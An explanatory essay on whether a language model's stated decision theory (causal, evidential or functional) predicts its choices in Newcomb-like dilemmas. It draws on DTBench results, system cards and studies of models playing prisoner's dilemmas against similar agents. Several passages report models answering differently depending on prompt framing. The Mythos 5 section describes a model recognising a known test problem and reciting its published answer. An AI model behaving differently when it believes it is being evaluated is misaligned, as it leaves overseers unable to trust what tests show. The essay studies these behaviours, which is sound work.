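# How well a language model's stated decision theory predicts its choices in new dilemmas

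## What does it mean for a stated decision rule to predict a choice?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure how its options will turn out. Its rival theories agree about most everyday choices but disagree about some problems in which someone has predicted the agent's choice in advance, or in which a copy of the agent is also choosing. People rarely face such problems. AI systems may well face them, because other agents can duplicate or inspect a system's code and weights, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Large language models can also discuss these theories, and anyone can ask a model which one it follows, but the answer may not help predict what the model will do.

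Suppose a model has answered two decision problems. In Newcomb's problem, it took one box and gave up a guaranteed $1,000. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, it cooperated, although defecting would have earned it $1,000 more whatever the copy did. The model says it follows functional decision theory (FDT), which roughly tells an agent to choose as if it were determining what every copy and every accurate prediction of it will do. We then give the model a dilemma that nobody has given it before. It owns a house that may have termites, and it has received a letter from an honest and very accurate predictor. The predictor sends this letter in exactly two cases: the house is sound and the model will respond by paying $1,000, or the house has termites and the model will not pay. Will the model pay?

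Two sensible ways of forecasting the model's choice give opposite answers. One is to apply the theory the model states, FDT, which recommends refusing because payment does nothing about termites. On that basis, the model will refuse. The other is to use only the model's past choices. It has twice given up a sure thousand where doing so went together with something much better. Paying goes together with a sound house, so on that basis the model will pay.

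A decision rule is a general principle for choosing an option in any decision problem, and a model's stated rule is the one it says it follows or endorses. The battery is the finite set of dilemmas for which the model's choices are on record. Choice extrapolation means forecasting a new choice from those records alone. Forecasts from the stated rule and from choice extrapolation are both guesses about the model's policy, which is its actual tendency to choose across all possible inputs.

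A stated decision rule can predict a model's choices whether or not the rule is correct. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which sets out FDT, mentions as a foil a rule that picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. If a model stated this rule and always followed it, its choices would be perfectly predictable from the statement. The model would also have taken one box and cooperated, because "one" comes before "two" and "cooperate" before "defect", so the record above fits the alphabetical rule as well as it fits FDT.

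### Newcomb's problem and its threshold

In Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The predictor is usually right, and the agent knows all of this.

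| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column, but most agents who take one box leave rich, unlike most who take both.

How good must the predictor be before that second consideration has any force? Let M be the sum the opaque box may hold, T the sure sum, and p the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the agent makes. An agent who takes one box can expect pM. An agent who takes both gets T for certain, plus M if the predictor erred, which comes to T + (1 − p)M. One-boxing therefore has the higher evidential expected value when

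pM > T + (1 − p)M,

which rearranges to

p > (M + T)/(2M).

With the usual sums, the threshold accuracy is 0.5005, barely better than a coin flip. Neal (2026) works through the same calculation in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* and notes that the threshold is still only 0.55 when the large sum is ten times the small one. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

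People's intuitions do not follow the formula. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were 60% accurate, but Neal thinks many people would take one. A stated rule lets a forecaster make a definite prediction here. A model might take one box at 99% for many reasons, but if it says it follows the evidential rule behind this calculation and values only the money, it ought to take one box at 60% and 51% as well, and both boxes at 50%.

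The calculation assumes that the agent knows nothing else that bears on the prediction. Neal discusses a game-show vignette in which the oracle asked a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and philosophy graduate students in the story overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can therefore work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty, and taking both boxes then follows from the evidential rule too. A language model that knows how models like it usually answer may be in a similar position.

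### Three decision rules

The three main decision theories all tell an agent to maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They differ over which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act a with the highest E[U | A = a, x], the agent's expected utility U given that it does a and has observed x. This expectation takes into account everything the act is evidence for. The threshold above comes from this calculation.

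Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected causal consequences, meaning the act a that maximizes E[U | do(A = a), x]. The "do" marks an imagined intervention that sets the act to a, revises whatever the act causes, and leaves everything else as it was. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the act doesn't affect its contents. If q is the agent's probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth qM and two-boxing is worth qM + T, so CDT favors two-boxing by T for any value of q.

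Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends whichever output of the agent's decision procedure gives the best results, counting its effects everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator influences the other, but both will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, and it makes little sense to imagine only one of them giving a different answer. The FDT agent therefore imagines changing the output of the function itself. In simplified notation, it maximises E[U | do(F(x) = a)], where F is its decision function. In Newcomb's problem, this calculation differs from EDT's but gives the same expected values, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

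In that last formula, the agent no longer conditions on its observation x. Decision theorists call such a rule updateless, meaning that the agent responds as it would have wanted to commit to responding before it saw anything. MacDermott and colleagues treat this feature as separable from FDT's unusual view of what depends on what. Combining the two features in different ways gives them six theories, including an updateless EDT that differs from FDT only on problems whose coherence philosophers question. If a model's stated theory is "EDT", it is therefore still unclear whether the rule is updateless.

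FDT may also fail to give a single prediction. Applying it requires knowing which facts depend on the output of a decision function, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a method for discovering this from observation and experiment. The answer is usually obvious in a textbook dilemma, but in a messier one, two people who both accept FDT could disagree about these dependencies and so predict opposite choices.

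### Six problems, and where the rules disagree

This literature relies mainly on the following problems, which are all Newcomb-like. In each one, the agent's choice is evidence about a prediction of that choice, or about some other fact, but doesn't cause the prediction or the fact.

| Problem | What the agent faces | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | A predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if it expected the agent to leave a visible $1,000 behind. | two boxes (disputed) | one box (disputed) | one box |
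| Twin prisoner's dilemma | The agent and its psychological twin choose separately. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect; a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator nothing. | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | A lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smoking is pleasant and does not itself cause cancer. | smoke | refrain (disputed) | smoke |
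| Parfit's hitchhiker | A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy rescues people from the desert only if they will pay $1,000 on arrival. The agent has now arrived. | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | A perfect predictor tossed a coin. On heads it would have given $10,000 to an agent that would hand over $100 on tails. The coin fell tails, and it asks for the $100. | refuse | refuse | pay (disputed) |
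| XOR blackmail | An honest predictor's letter comes only if the house is sound and the agent will pay $1,000, or the house has $1,000,000 of termite damage and the agent will not pay. | refuse | pay | refuse |

EDT and FDT recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma, but different choices in the other four dilemmas. The model in the opening example had faced only the first two, so its choices could not show whether it followed EDT or FDT.

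In the termite letter case, an EDT agent that has received the letter pays, because it treats paying as a certain loss of $1,000 and refusing as a certain loss of $1,000,000. Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. An agent that would pay gets the letter only when the house is sound, and expects to lose $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t). An agent that would refuse expects to lose $1,000,000 × t. FDT recommends refusing because being the sort of agent that pays only adds to the expected loss. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Soares and Fallenstein, has an earlier version in which the victim is an AI that plays the stock market and the price is $100 million.

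Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying only loses $100. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent refuses to pay under CDT and EDT but pays under updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss the case in their paper, but the "pay" under FDT follows if one reads the theory as updateless, as MacDermott and colleagues do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that updateless reasoning makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee all the possible situations, a restriction that matters for unfamiliar dilemmas.

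The best-known dispute is over what EDT recommends in the smoking lesion problem. On the usual account, smoking is evidence of the lesion that causes cancer, so an EDT agent abstains even though smoking itself is harmless. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied with what became known as the tickle defence. He argued that the lesion leads to smoking by causing a desire to smoke, so once an agent notices that desire (the "tickle"), smoking gives it no further evidence of the lesion. Cancer is then equally probable whether or not the agent smokes, and EDT recommends smoking. Eells extended the argument to Newcomb's problem. If an agent's beliefs and desires cause both its choice and the prediction of it, an agent who knows them learns nothing more about the prediction from choosing, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

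The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lists the main objections. Some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires. Others know them but not the mechanism that turns them into a choice, so they still learn something from the choice itself. The predictor may also know more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. Fallenstein, writing on the Alignment Forum, thinks an AI would avoid the problem because it would know its own utility function. That is plausible for a program with an explicit utility function, but it assumes a good deal of self-knowledge in a language model, whose goals nobody wrote down in that form.

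Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses the smoking lesion as a running example because it seems relatively uncontroversial, a plain case of what statisticians call confounding. Yudkowsky and Soares call it badly confused and want philosophers to drop it. Both papers note that if everyone in the population followed EDT, the lesion could not influence who smokes, and the correlation that is supposed to deter the EDT agent from smoking would vanish. The termite letter is a better test for a model whose stated theory is EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the tickle defence does not help in that dilemma, because the EDT agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge.

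Causal decision theory (CDT) may not recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Neal argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating the chooser's thoughts. The chooser then cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to fill that box, so CDT recommends taking one box. Neal regards simulating a person this way as fantastic technology, but running a language model twice is routine. A model that takes one box could therefore be following CDT with an accurate understanding of its situation.

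A novel case here is a dilemma outside the battery that differs from it in structure, not only in wording or numbers. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor has filled the large one only if it expected the agent to leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares show that this problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with the full box in place of the rescue. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and also take both boxes, perhaps because cheating a rescuer feels like betrayal. If models share that inconsistency, a forecast based on structure can fail when only the story changes, whether the forecast came from the stated rule or from the record.

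### Four things a model might be saying

A model that says "I follow FDT" may be making any of several claims. It may be endorsing FDT as the right account of rational choice. It may be predicting its own behavior, for example that it would refuse if it received a blackmail letter. It may be explaining a choice it has already made, for example that it took one box because the predictor was modelling its reasoning. Or it may be judging a hypothetical case, for example that a person who gets the letter should refuse.

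A person can sincerely endorse a decision theory and still correctly predict that they will act against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a causal decision theorist who holds that two-boxing is the rational act in Newcomb's problem, but also that a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box. Such a person endorses CDT and correctly expects to take one box. Forecasting their choice from the endorsement would give the wrong answer, and it would be better to ask them what they will do. Philosophers dispute whether an agent can answer that question while still deliberating. Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for its own acts. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, disagrees.

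An explanation can carry information that the choice itself lacks, though it comes after the fact and so is easy to invent. A CDT agent and an FDT agent both refuse to pay in the termite dilemma, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's account they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent says it would have had the same letter and the same termites and been $1,000 poorer, while the FDT agent says the letter would never have come. Only the FDT agent's reasoning leads to paying Parfit's driver, and a forecaster who had seen just the two refusals could not tell which agent would do so.

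Verdicts need the most care, because most of the "choices" that researchers have recorded from language models are verdicts. For example, a model reads a description of Newcomb's problem and writes "one box", but there are no real boxes and nobody acts on the answer. If the model's stated rule agrees with its verdicts, that shows the model talks about decision theory consistently. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do as an agent with money to spend, facing another copy of itself. Experimenters could stage a real twin dilemma by running two copies of a model and carrying out whatever they choose. A forecast that proved accurate there would deserve more confidence than one tested only on written dilemmas.

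### Predictive and incremental validity

One letter about termites cannot show which forecasting method is better, since either could be right once by luck. Psychologists and others who build tests assess this in two ways. Predictive validity is how accurately a measure forecasts later behaviour that was not used to construct it. Incremental validity is how much accuracy the measure adds to a forecast that already uses the other evidence.

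In a hypothetical test, researchers give a model 100 new cases, each with two options. Before seeing its answers, they write down which option its stated rule predicts and which option choice extrapolation predicts. They then count how many of the model's answers match each set of predictions.

| | Extrapolation right | Extrapolation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rule right | 62 | 8 |
| Stated rule wrong | 18 | 12 |

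The stated rule predicted the choice correctly in 70 of 100 cases, so its predictive validity, measured as simple accuracy, is 70%. Extrapolating from the record was 80% accurate, so it is the better method if only one can be used.

The 70% does not show whether the statement adds anything to the record. The two forecasts disagreed in 26 cases, of which the record was right in 18 and the statement in 8. A forecaster who already has the record gains from the statement only by knowing when to defer to it. Suppose that ten of the 26 are cases like the hitchhiker's, where the agent has already received its benefit and must decide whether to pay, and that in those ten the statement was right seven times and the record three. Following the statement in those ten cases and the record everywhere else raises the number of correct forecasts from 80 to 80 − 3 + 7 = 84, so the statement's incremental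 validity is four percentage points. If the eight cases where the statement was right had been scattered with no pattern, its incremental validity would have been zero, but its predictive validity would still have been 70%.

The forecaster has to define the exception for hitchhiker-like cases beforehand, using other dilemmas, because anyone who searches through 26 disagreements afterward will find some feature that makes the statement seem more predictive than it is.

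## What do language models say about decision theory, and what do they choose?

A model's stated decision theory is a poor guide to its choices if the model can't work out what the theory recommends. Suppose a model says it follows FDT but misapplies it to the termite letter and pays. A forecaster who applied FDT correctly would have predicted a refusal, and that prediction would have been wrong only because the model misapplied the theory.

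### How well models understand the theories

The main test of this ability is DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 407 have correct answers, such as questions about what CDT would recommend in a given scenario. The other 130, which are about attitudes, ask what the agent should do or which theory the model agrees with, and have no official right answer. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of the questions by hand, and Emery Cooper, a second expert, checked the answers independently.

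In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the first part right, missing about eight questions. Random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best models therefore have little room left to improve on the test. If a model's stated rule fails to predict its choice in a textbook-style dilemma, ignorance of the theory is an unlikely explanation for Fable but a likely one for weaker models.

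A model may know what each theory recommends without having stable opinions about the theories. Cooper and colleagues also tested whether a model's reported beliefs and preferences on conceptual questions are consistent with each other. For example, they ask one copy of a model for the probability of A and another for the probability of A and B, then check that the second number is no higher than the first. Even the highest-scoring models fall well short of the maximum score, so a forecaster who asks a model for its views twice may get contradictory answers.

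### Better-informed models give more EDT answers

On the attitude questions, which test which way models lean when CDT and EDT conflict, models that do better on the first part of DTBench give more of the answers that EDT recommends. The correlation coefficient, r, is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together along a straight line. Here r is 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's, and about 0.8 across all the models tested.

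The 0.97 figure is high enough that a forecaster could estimate a new Claude model's overall rate of EDT answers from its test score, without asking which theory it follows. It would therefore take strong evidence to show that the stated theory adds information about the overall rate. The test score is less useful for predicting a model's answer to a single dilemma, since two models could agree with EDT equally often but on different questions.

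Nobody has established why the correlation exists. One possibility is that all models lean equally towards EDT and the more capable ones are better at working out what it recommends. The benchmark's makers tested this by comparing models' attitudes to a scenario while controlling for how well they answered factual questions about it. Overall ability still predicted EDT answers, so better understanding of the scenario can't be the whole explanation. Some people suspect that the models have absorbed arguments from LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular. The high figure for Anthropic is also hard to interpret because its flagship models' preference for EDT follows their release dates just as closely, so anything else that Anthropic changed steadily over the same period could be responsible.

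Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published with those models in June, reproduces the correlation. It also reports that understanding and agreement with EDT both rise when a model can use more computation to answer. The benchmark's makers looked for a similar effect of effort on attitudes in the most recent models, but the data were too noisy to tell. If the effect is real, a forecaster should record a model's choices at the same effort setting it will use for the new dilemma.

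### What models say when asked outright

The strongest models don't usually name EDT when asked which decision theory is correct. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 samples. Fable often added that it preferred the wider family of theories popular on LessWrong, which includes updateless decision theory. Its stated preference is therefore perfectly consistent but somewhat vague, and it doesn't definitely predict what Fable will choose when theories in that family disagree.

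Some models are less consistent. One DTBench question states that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing in a 2013 survey of LessWrong users, and asks whether, in light of this, the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 answered "CDT" in 118 of 997 samples, so a forecaster who asked it only once would have had about a one in eight chance of getting the minority answer. The researchers then trained the model in a way that roughly doubled the share of "CDT" answers.

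Claude Opus 4.7 gave EDT's answer to most of the attitude questions, but one commentator reports that it says no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. Its answers are compatible with rejecting EDT, because FDT and EDT agree on nearly all of those questions. But FDT doesn't explain its choices much better than EDT does. One of DTBench's makers reviewed 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not always give the EDT answer, after excluding questions that also depend on something other than decision theory. This expert judged that FDT and EDT recommend the same answer on 13 of the 17, so FDT can't explain why Opus 4.7 departed from EDT on those 13.

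Answers to some of the attitude questions that the expert set aside can look like endorsements of a decision theory without being so. In one, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the user. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which the benchmark counts as the CDT answer. But someone who rejects CDT could easily answer "no" because they think an assistant's duties are limited.

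The wording of a prompt can also reverse a choice. Fable consistently endorses FDT, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Yet one person who tested various models reports that Fable takes both boxes under a default prompt, and takes one only when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. Unlike LessWrong, philosophers lean towards taking both boxes. In a 2020 survey, about 39% of them chose both, more than chose one, and specialists in decision theory favoured both more strongly.

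This is an informal report, but if it holds up, Fable's default answer may be closer to an estimate of expert opinion than to a choice of its own. The hundred endorsements would then predict Fable's choices poorly under the default prompt and well under the other one. Choices recorded under the default prompt would be a bad guide to what Fable does under the other prompt.

### Mythos 5 on questions where FDT and EDT disagree

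The June system card comes closest to comparing a model's stated theory with its recorded answers. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards, so Fable's endorsement of FDT is evidence about Mythos too. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5, while answering DTBench's attitude questions, explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT and not with CDT, and it always gave the answer it had attributed to FDT and EDT. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not with EDT, and it gave FDT's answer in 10.

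A forecaster who predicted every answer using FDT, as Mythos 5 understood it, would have been right 100 times out of 102. Using EDT would have given at most 92 correct predictions, and using CDT only 10. Almost all the information that separates FDT from EDT is in the 12 disagreements. A forecaster who had seen only the 90 agreements could reasonably have concluded that the model follows EDT, and would then have been right about at most two of the 12. Fable's statement that it prefers FDT would have corrected the mistake.

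This is limited evidence. Even if the twelve cases were independent, 10 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 95%. Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends on these questions, so the count relies on Mythos 5's own conclusions. The model also reached each conclusion in the same transcript as its answer, so the count measures how often it acts on a conclusion it has just written down. An answer is easier to predict from such a conclusion than from a statement made in another conversation.

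A further doubt comes from a transcript in which Mythos 5 considered a version of XOR blackmail. After receiving the letter, the agent can either pay $100 million or, according to EDT, lose $150 million to a scandal. Mythos 5 worked through the theories and concluded that the agent should refuse to pay. But it also recognized the problem, named the paper in which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss it, recalled that they argue for refusing, and wrote that the expected answer was no. Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested may have influenced the result. Mythos 5 might give the same answer to an unfamiliar dilemma with the same structure, but this transcript can't show that because the model remembered the published solution.

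Anthropic's 2026 system cards for two later releases, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, list no section on decision theory.

### Shrinking the million to $1,001

Changing the numbers in a famous problem is a cheap way to find out whether a model is applying a rule or repeating an answer. Suppose the opaque box in Newcomb's problem may hold $1,001 instead of $1,000,000, while the visible sum is still $1,000. The threshold accuracy from the earlier formula becomes

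(1,001 + 1,000)/(2 × 1,001) = 2,001/2,002 ≈ 0.9995.

With a 99% accurate predictor, an agent can expect 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99 from taking one box and $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001 = $1,010.01 from taking both. EDT and FDT therefore now recommend taking both boxes. With a perfect predictor, taking one box still earns $1 more than taking both.

In early 2026, a LessWrong user asked seven models for their "personal" answers to Newcomb's problem, and all seven chose one box. The user then asked whether their answers would change if the $1 million prize were $1,001 instead. Only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes. Gemini 3 stayed with one box but was much less confident, and Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer the second time.

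DeepSeek assumed the predictor was 99% accurate, calculated the expected payoffs, and went from 70% confidence in one-boxing to 95% confidence in two-boxing. Grok 4 did the same calculation and got about $990 for one box and about $1,010 for both, but still took one box. Given the accuracy it had assumed, that choice contradicts both EDT and FDT.

Claude Opus 4.5 also stayed with one box because, it said, the structure of the problem had not changed. It added that if it switched at low stakes, it would never have been a principled one-boxer, only an agent following expected values. This misdescribes EDT and FDT, since both theories tell an agent to follow expected values. At 99% accuracy, a model that still takes one box on principle is following some other rule, perhaps just "take one box in Newcomb's problem". But Claude compared $1,001 with $1,000, which are the payoffs with a perfect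 predictor, and if the predictor is perfect, both theories recommend taking one box.

The prompt didn't specify the predictor's accuracy, so the test can't distinguish between a model that ignores the numbers and one that assumes a perfect predictor. A better version would set the accuracy at 99% in one prompt and 99.99% in another, since EDT recommends taking two boxes in the first and one in the second. The user also took few samples and, for most models, asked the follow-up question in the same conversation, where a tendency to stay consistent with earlier answers could have kept some of them from switching.

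Even a switch from one box to two when the prize shrinks has more than one explanation. A model that is unsure which theory is right might take one box in the original problem because choosing correctly is worth $999,000 if one-boxers are right and only $1,000 if two-boxers are right. With the smaller prize and a perfect predictor, those figures become $1 and $1,000, so the same uncertainty favours two boxes.

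The user also asked the models about the smoking lesion problem, and every one that answered chose to smoke, though Kimi was not very confident. FDT recommends taking one box and smoking. According to the tickle defence, however, EDT also recommends smoking.

### Choosing against a similar agent

The largest recent set of choices comes from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and told them to maximise their own points. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The models were also told that the other agent had the same information and that its decision-making was X% similar to their own, with X going from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

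The researchers first tried the simpler phrase "you are X% similar to your opponent", but some models took this to mean similarity in values or style, while others took it to mean the chance that the two answers would match. So the final wording specified similarity in how the two agents "reason and come to conclusions" about the same strategic problem. The researchers took ten samples at each similarity level, mostly at low reasoning effort, and got these results.

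| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | none at first, then a sharp switch to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | none at first, then a gradual rise to full cooperation |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | rises from none to full cooperation |
| GPT 5.4 mini | none at any level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to none |
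| GPT-4o | mixes both actions throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

The first six models reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. When the prompt left out similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. A forecaster who had seen only ordinary prisoner's dilemmas would therefore have had no evidence that six of these models cooperate with an agent like themselves.

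### What the models' reasoning said

Kundu and colleagues had another model look for 17 kinds of justification in the written reasoning. Maximising one's own payoff was important throughout, and concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. As the stated similarity rose, the models argued more often that similar players will probably reach the same decision, and at some levels this argument appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. The models mostly present cooperation as the way to score the most points, so it doesn't look like kindness to a fellow AI.

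GPT 5.4 mini reasoned as a causal decision theorist would, even at 100% similarity. It wrote that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and that both players will defect because they reason the same way. Claude Haiku 4.5 used both causal and evidential reasoning. In one transcript at 80% similarity it calculated that cooperating had the higher expected payoff, and in another it defected because defection is dominant. At 100% it argued that an identical reasoner would also see that defection is dominant. This may be why its cooperation drops sharply at the top of the scale, since greater similarity would make it more certain that the other player will defect.

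The models that calculated expected payoffs had to assume what the other player does when it doesn't match their choice. Let b be the probability of a match. If a player who doesn't match always defects, cooperating earns 2b points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when b exceeds 50%. If a player who doesn't match always does the opposite, defecting earns b + 3(1 − b), and cooperating is better only when b exceeds 75%. Most of these models made the first assumption. Haiku's calculation at b = 80% used the second, giving 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting.

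Two models could both say they follow EDT, understand it perfectly, and still make opposite choices at 60% similarity because they interpret "60% similar" differently. FDT is even harder to apply to a partly similar agent. A model's choices at 50% and 70% similarity may well predict its choice at 60% better than its stated theory does.

### How well a formal rule anticipated the choices

Kundu and colleagues proposed their own rule to describe the models' behaviour. A player considering a switch in strategy assumes that the other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep their current strategy. If both are defecting, switching to cooperation is worth 2b points, which is more than the current 1 point when b is above one half. If both are cooperating, switching to defection is worth b + 3(1 − b) points, which is more than the current 2 points when b is below one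 half. The rule therefore puts the boundary between cooperation and defection at 50% similarity.

At low reasoning effort, the six responsive models reached full cooperation somewhat later than that. Gemini 3 Flash came much closer when the researchers raised its effort, and at the highest setting it switched sharply at about 50%.

Under the same rule, multiplying every payoff by the same number should not move the boundary, and multiplying by 3 and by 10 made no notable difference. If a player still gives up 1 point by cooperating, raising the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 points should move the boundary to 20%, and raising it to 10 points should move it to 10%. With these higher rewards, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost always once similarity reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. GPT 5.4 mini kept defecting. Haiku cooperated more at low similarity, but its cooperation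 still dropped near the top of the similarity range.

A forecaster who relied only on the original choices might have expected all three responsive models to keep switching at 60% similarity or higher, and would have been wrong about a wide range of cases. Gemini's written reasoning would have helped, because one transcript from the original game, at 20% similarity, includes the rule that cooperation is the better choice when similarity exceeds (T − R)/(T − P). Here T is the lone defector's payoff, R the reward for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. With the new payoffs, that formula gives 20% and 10%, the same boundaries as the researchers' rule.

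Nobody used the formula to make a forecast, though. The researchers also developed their own rule partly to capture how the models had adapted to the changed payoffs, so its success there shows only that it fits known results well.

The rule had held up under large changes in the numbers, but it did worse when the structure of the game changed to include a third player. In this version, each player can keep one unit or put it in a common pot, and every unit in the pot returns half a unit to each of the three. If everyone is keeping their unit, a player who switches to contributing can expect 0.5 + b, against 1 for keeping it, so the boundary is again 50%. But only Gemini contributed at high rates from 60% similarity onwards. DeepSeek and Gemma, which had followed the rule well with two players, never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Gemma contributed only at 100% similarity.

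Changes in wording could matter as much. When the researchers gave the percentage difference instead of the percentage similarity, Gemini's and GPT 5.4 mini's choices hardly changed. Gemma stopped cooperating except when told that the other agent was 0% different, and Haiku defected throughout. Yet when the researchers named the test behind the similarity score, Haiku's odd peak disappeared and it cooperated more as similarity rose. No decision theory distinguishes "90% similar" from "10% different", so a forecast from any stated theory would have missed these effects unless the forecaster already knew how sensitive each model was to wording.

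Some models also cooperated in response to uninformative similarity scores. Gemini and Haiku responded to scores that supposedly came from random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded these scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score reached 100%. An agent that follows EDT should ignore a score that gives no evidence about the other player, so these choices fit EDT less well than the threshold behaviour suggests.

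In a final experiment, Kundu and colleagues had five of the models play one another, using similarity scores based on how often their answers to existing tests agreed. With scores from tests of moral judgement and personality, players averaged about 1.7 points, most of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. With scores from a very hard exam, on which the models' answers often differed, they averaged 1.02. The researchers also let each model judge its similarity to another by reading the other's answers and reasoning, without seeing its own. The models gave high scores even for the hard exam, and the average payoff for that exam rose to 1.62.

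## How far can past choices settle what a model will do in a new dilemma?

Six of the nine models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperate fully with an agent that is 80% or 90% similar to them. Their choices at 85% are easy to forecast, because the prompt gives similarity as a number and 85% lies between two tested values. No such scale connects Newcomb's problem to the termite letter. A forecaster who knows only that a model took one box and cooperated with its twin must first decide which of those cases the letter resembles, and in what respect.

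### Ways of extrapolating

The simplest method is to copy the model's answer from the most similar recorded case. Its success depends on what counts as similar. In one sample question that Kundu and colleagues print from a set of Newcomb-like problems, Alice is about to play Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and must decide whether to buy and wear a sleep mask. The case with the most similar wording is Newcomb's problem, but Alice is deciding whether to avoid information, and a model's habit of taking one box doesn't settle how it will answer that. A case in which an agent can bind itself in advance might be a better match in structure, since a mask would keep Alice from seeing a full box and then taking both.

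A forecaster can instead fit a rule or a utility function to the whole record. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They assumed that the further an outcome's utility is above the alternative's, the more likely a model is to choose it. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

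This method treats two situations as alike if the same outcomes are at stake, whatever the model has to do to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this assumption by having models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that if the work won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked highly or one it had ranked low. A panel of other language models, which did not see the promise, preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, the panel preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. Utilities that forecast one kind of choice almost perfectly were useless for forecasting effort. This is a harsh test, because writing a better essay is quite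 unlike picking one of two options. Forecasting from one written dilemma to another should be easier.

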